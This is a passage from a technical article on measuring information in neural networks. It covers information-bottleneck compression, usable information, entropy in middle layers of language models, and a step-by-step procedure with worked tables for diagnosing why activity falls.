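Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, reproduced the result with tanh. With ReLU, the second phase disappeared, although networks without compression could still perform well on new inputs. They traced the difference to the bins. Suppose a tanh unit receives an input of 1 or 2:

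| Weight | Activation for input 1 | Activation for input 2 | Same bin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.964 | No |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.99999 | Yes |

With the larger weight, both activations are in the top bin, so the estimate doesn't distinguish the two inputs. The measured information falls even though the unit is more active and its exact activations still differ.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true amount of information about the input could not have fallen. A tanh network without noise almost always gives different inputs different states. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer therefore contains 12 bits about the input throughout training. With continuous inputs, the value is infinite. ReLU can lose information because it turns all negative sums into zero. The fall in the binned estimates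 did reflect a real change, because states for inputs of the same class were clustering together.

To make mutual information meaningful, Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the hidden units as part of the network. A network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without a small amount of this noise. The noise made inputs with nearby states truly hard to distinguish, and in some of these networks, information fell during training as clusters formed. But the researchers also found evidence that this compression may not cause better performance on new inputs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses the difference between noise in the network and noise that exists only in the measurement.

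*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in networks whose units, unlike tanh units, do not level off. Saxe and colleagues themselves found that networks compressed the irrelevant part of an input while information about the whole input rose. So even a reliable measure of total information about the input would not show whether a network had kept the information about the target.

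### Information in language models

The same difficulty applies to language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same set of final states in a transformer. Individual components can still lose information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) notes that normalisation discards part of a vector and that additions to the residual stream can cancel. But if the final states together still identify the text, the amount of information about it, in the strict sense, has not fallen, although how hard it is to extract can change.

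Reports of compression in these models therefore depend on a coarser measure. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) scaled every state to length 1 and recorded how close it lay to a set of random directions. In OLMo2 7B, information about the input first rose during training and then slowly fell. Across several model families, models that kept more information about the output relative to the input did better on benchmarks. Because the measure ignores the length of each state, the fall reflects how the states' directions are arranged and cannot show whether activity decreased.

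Usable information is an alternative that makes the observer explicit. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) defines it as:

usable information = H(Y) − prediction error of the probe

Y is the property the probe predicts, and the prediction error is the probe's cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If Y is a feature that is present half the time, its entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an error of 0.47 bits, so the state contains at least 0.53 usable bits about the feature.

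Mutual information can never increase as a state passes through later layers without new input, but usable information can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, say that computation can create it. Suppose a state contains two random bits, and the property being probed is whether they differ. A linear probe gets no usable information from the bits. If the next layer computes whether they differ, the same kind of probe gets a full bit. Usable information can therefore help test whether a fall in activity makes a computation easier, but a low value doesn't prove loss, since a stronger probe might find more.

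### Compressed middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that states that looked compressed were often more useful than later ones. The researchers tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. In Pythia, the best layers were near the middle, where the states of a prompt's tokens were also most compressed.

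Compression here means low entropy across directions:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes. The entropy can fall without any loss. Two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 0.69. If a layer adds (10, 10) to both, they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the entropy drops to 0.016. The new states are about 15 times longer, and subtracting (10, 10) recovers the original states exactly.

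Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell mainly when components' outputs joined the residual stream, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes residual connections as tending to prevent the compression of information. A large shared vector may help reconcile these findings, because adding it would lower the entropy while keeping the information that distinguishes the tokens.

Low entropy doesn't explain all of the middle layers' advantage, because they also did better than the last layer in BERT, where entropy stayed high throughout. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layer with the lowest entropy did not have the best text representations. The last layer may do worse partly because training specialises it for predicting the next token. Still, the results show that a compressed state can serve later tasks well, so low entropy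 alone is not evidence of harmful loss.

### What each test predicts

The table gives the result each reading predicts if the test works as intended:

| Test | Interference suppressed | Information lost | Information hidden | Only scale changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes | Target as easy to read, or easier | Every probe at chance | At least one probe succeeds | No change |
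| Ablating the suspected cause | Distractor returns | Target returns | Output returns | Values grow, ranking stays the same |
| Patching in the earlier state | Interference returns | Target returns | No change if only the readout changed | Earlier scale returns |
| Restoring gain or bias | Little benefit | Output may grow but cannot detect the target | Output detects the target again | Output returns to its earlier size |
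| Rescaling the state | Interference stays low relative to the target | No recovery | Recovery only if the signal was below a threshold | Full recovery |
| Adding fixed noise | Target about as robust as before | Still at chance | Depends on the strength of the hidden signal | Target less robust |
| Sparse autoencoder | Distractor features shrink | Target features disappear | Target features may remain | All features shrink together |

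The same fall in activity can fit more than one column, depending on the target. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders, shrinking feature B reduced interference for the other outputs but was close to a loss for anything that needed B.

### A procedure for the two-feature example

The tests work best in an order that starts with simple measurements and leaves interventions until there is a specific explanation to check:

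1. Name the target, the state and the component that reads it. Measure the same inputs before and after the fall.
2. Rescale the later state to its earlier length and compare the two.
3. Probe for the target at several strengths, including zero, with control tasks and more than one kind of probe.
4. Measure interference relative to the strength of the target.
5. Add noise of a fixed size.
6. Reverse the suspected change and check the output on inputs with and without the target.

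The earlier example began with a state of (4.2, 1.6), made up of 3 units of target and 2 of distractor. The first five steps give these results for its three falls:

| Measurement | At the start | Distractor cut | Everything halved | Target removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 4.49 | 3.12 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| State rescaled to a norm of 4.49 | (4.2, 1.6) | (4.49, 0.23) | (4.2, 1.6) | (2.70, 3.60) |
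| Probe readings for targets of 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Interference as a share of the target | 40% | 4% | 40% | Undefined |
| Target strength divided by noise of 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The probe reads along the direction (1, −0.75), so the distractor doesn't affect its readings. Readings at several strengths matter because a single reading of zero could come from an input that never contained the target.

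When the network suppresses the distractor, the target keeps its full strength and interference falls to a tenth of its original level. To confirm that the suppression caused the improvement, researchers can add back the missing 1.8 units of distractor, which raises the error in the original readout from 0.12 back to 1.2.

Halving the whole state leaves its direction and the relative interference unchanged, so the fall in activity is only a change of scale. If there is no noise, doubling the state reverses the fall completely. If noise enters after the halving, doubling the state also doubles the noise, so the ratio of target to noise remains half what it would have been without the halving.

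When the target has been removed, the readings stay at zero however strong the target is in the input. Rescaling the state or changing the readout can't restore the signal, but patching in 3 units of target from an earlier state does. Researchers should then probe earlier layers, because the information may still be present there.

Testing for hidden information also requires checking the output. In the earlier example, lowering the component's threshold from 5 to 3 lets it respond to the starting state but not to the distractor alone, which has a reading of 1.2. Lowering the threshold to 1 would also restore the output, but the component would respond to both, so the output would not distinguish them.
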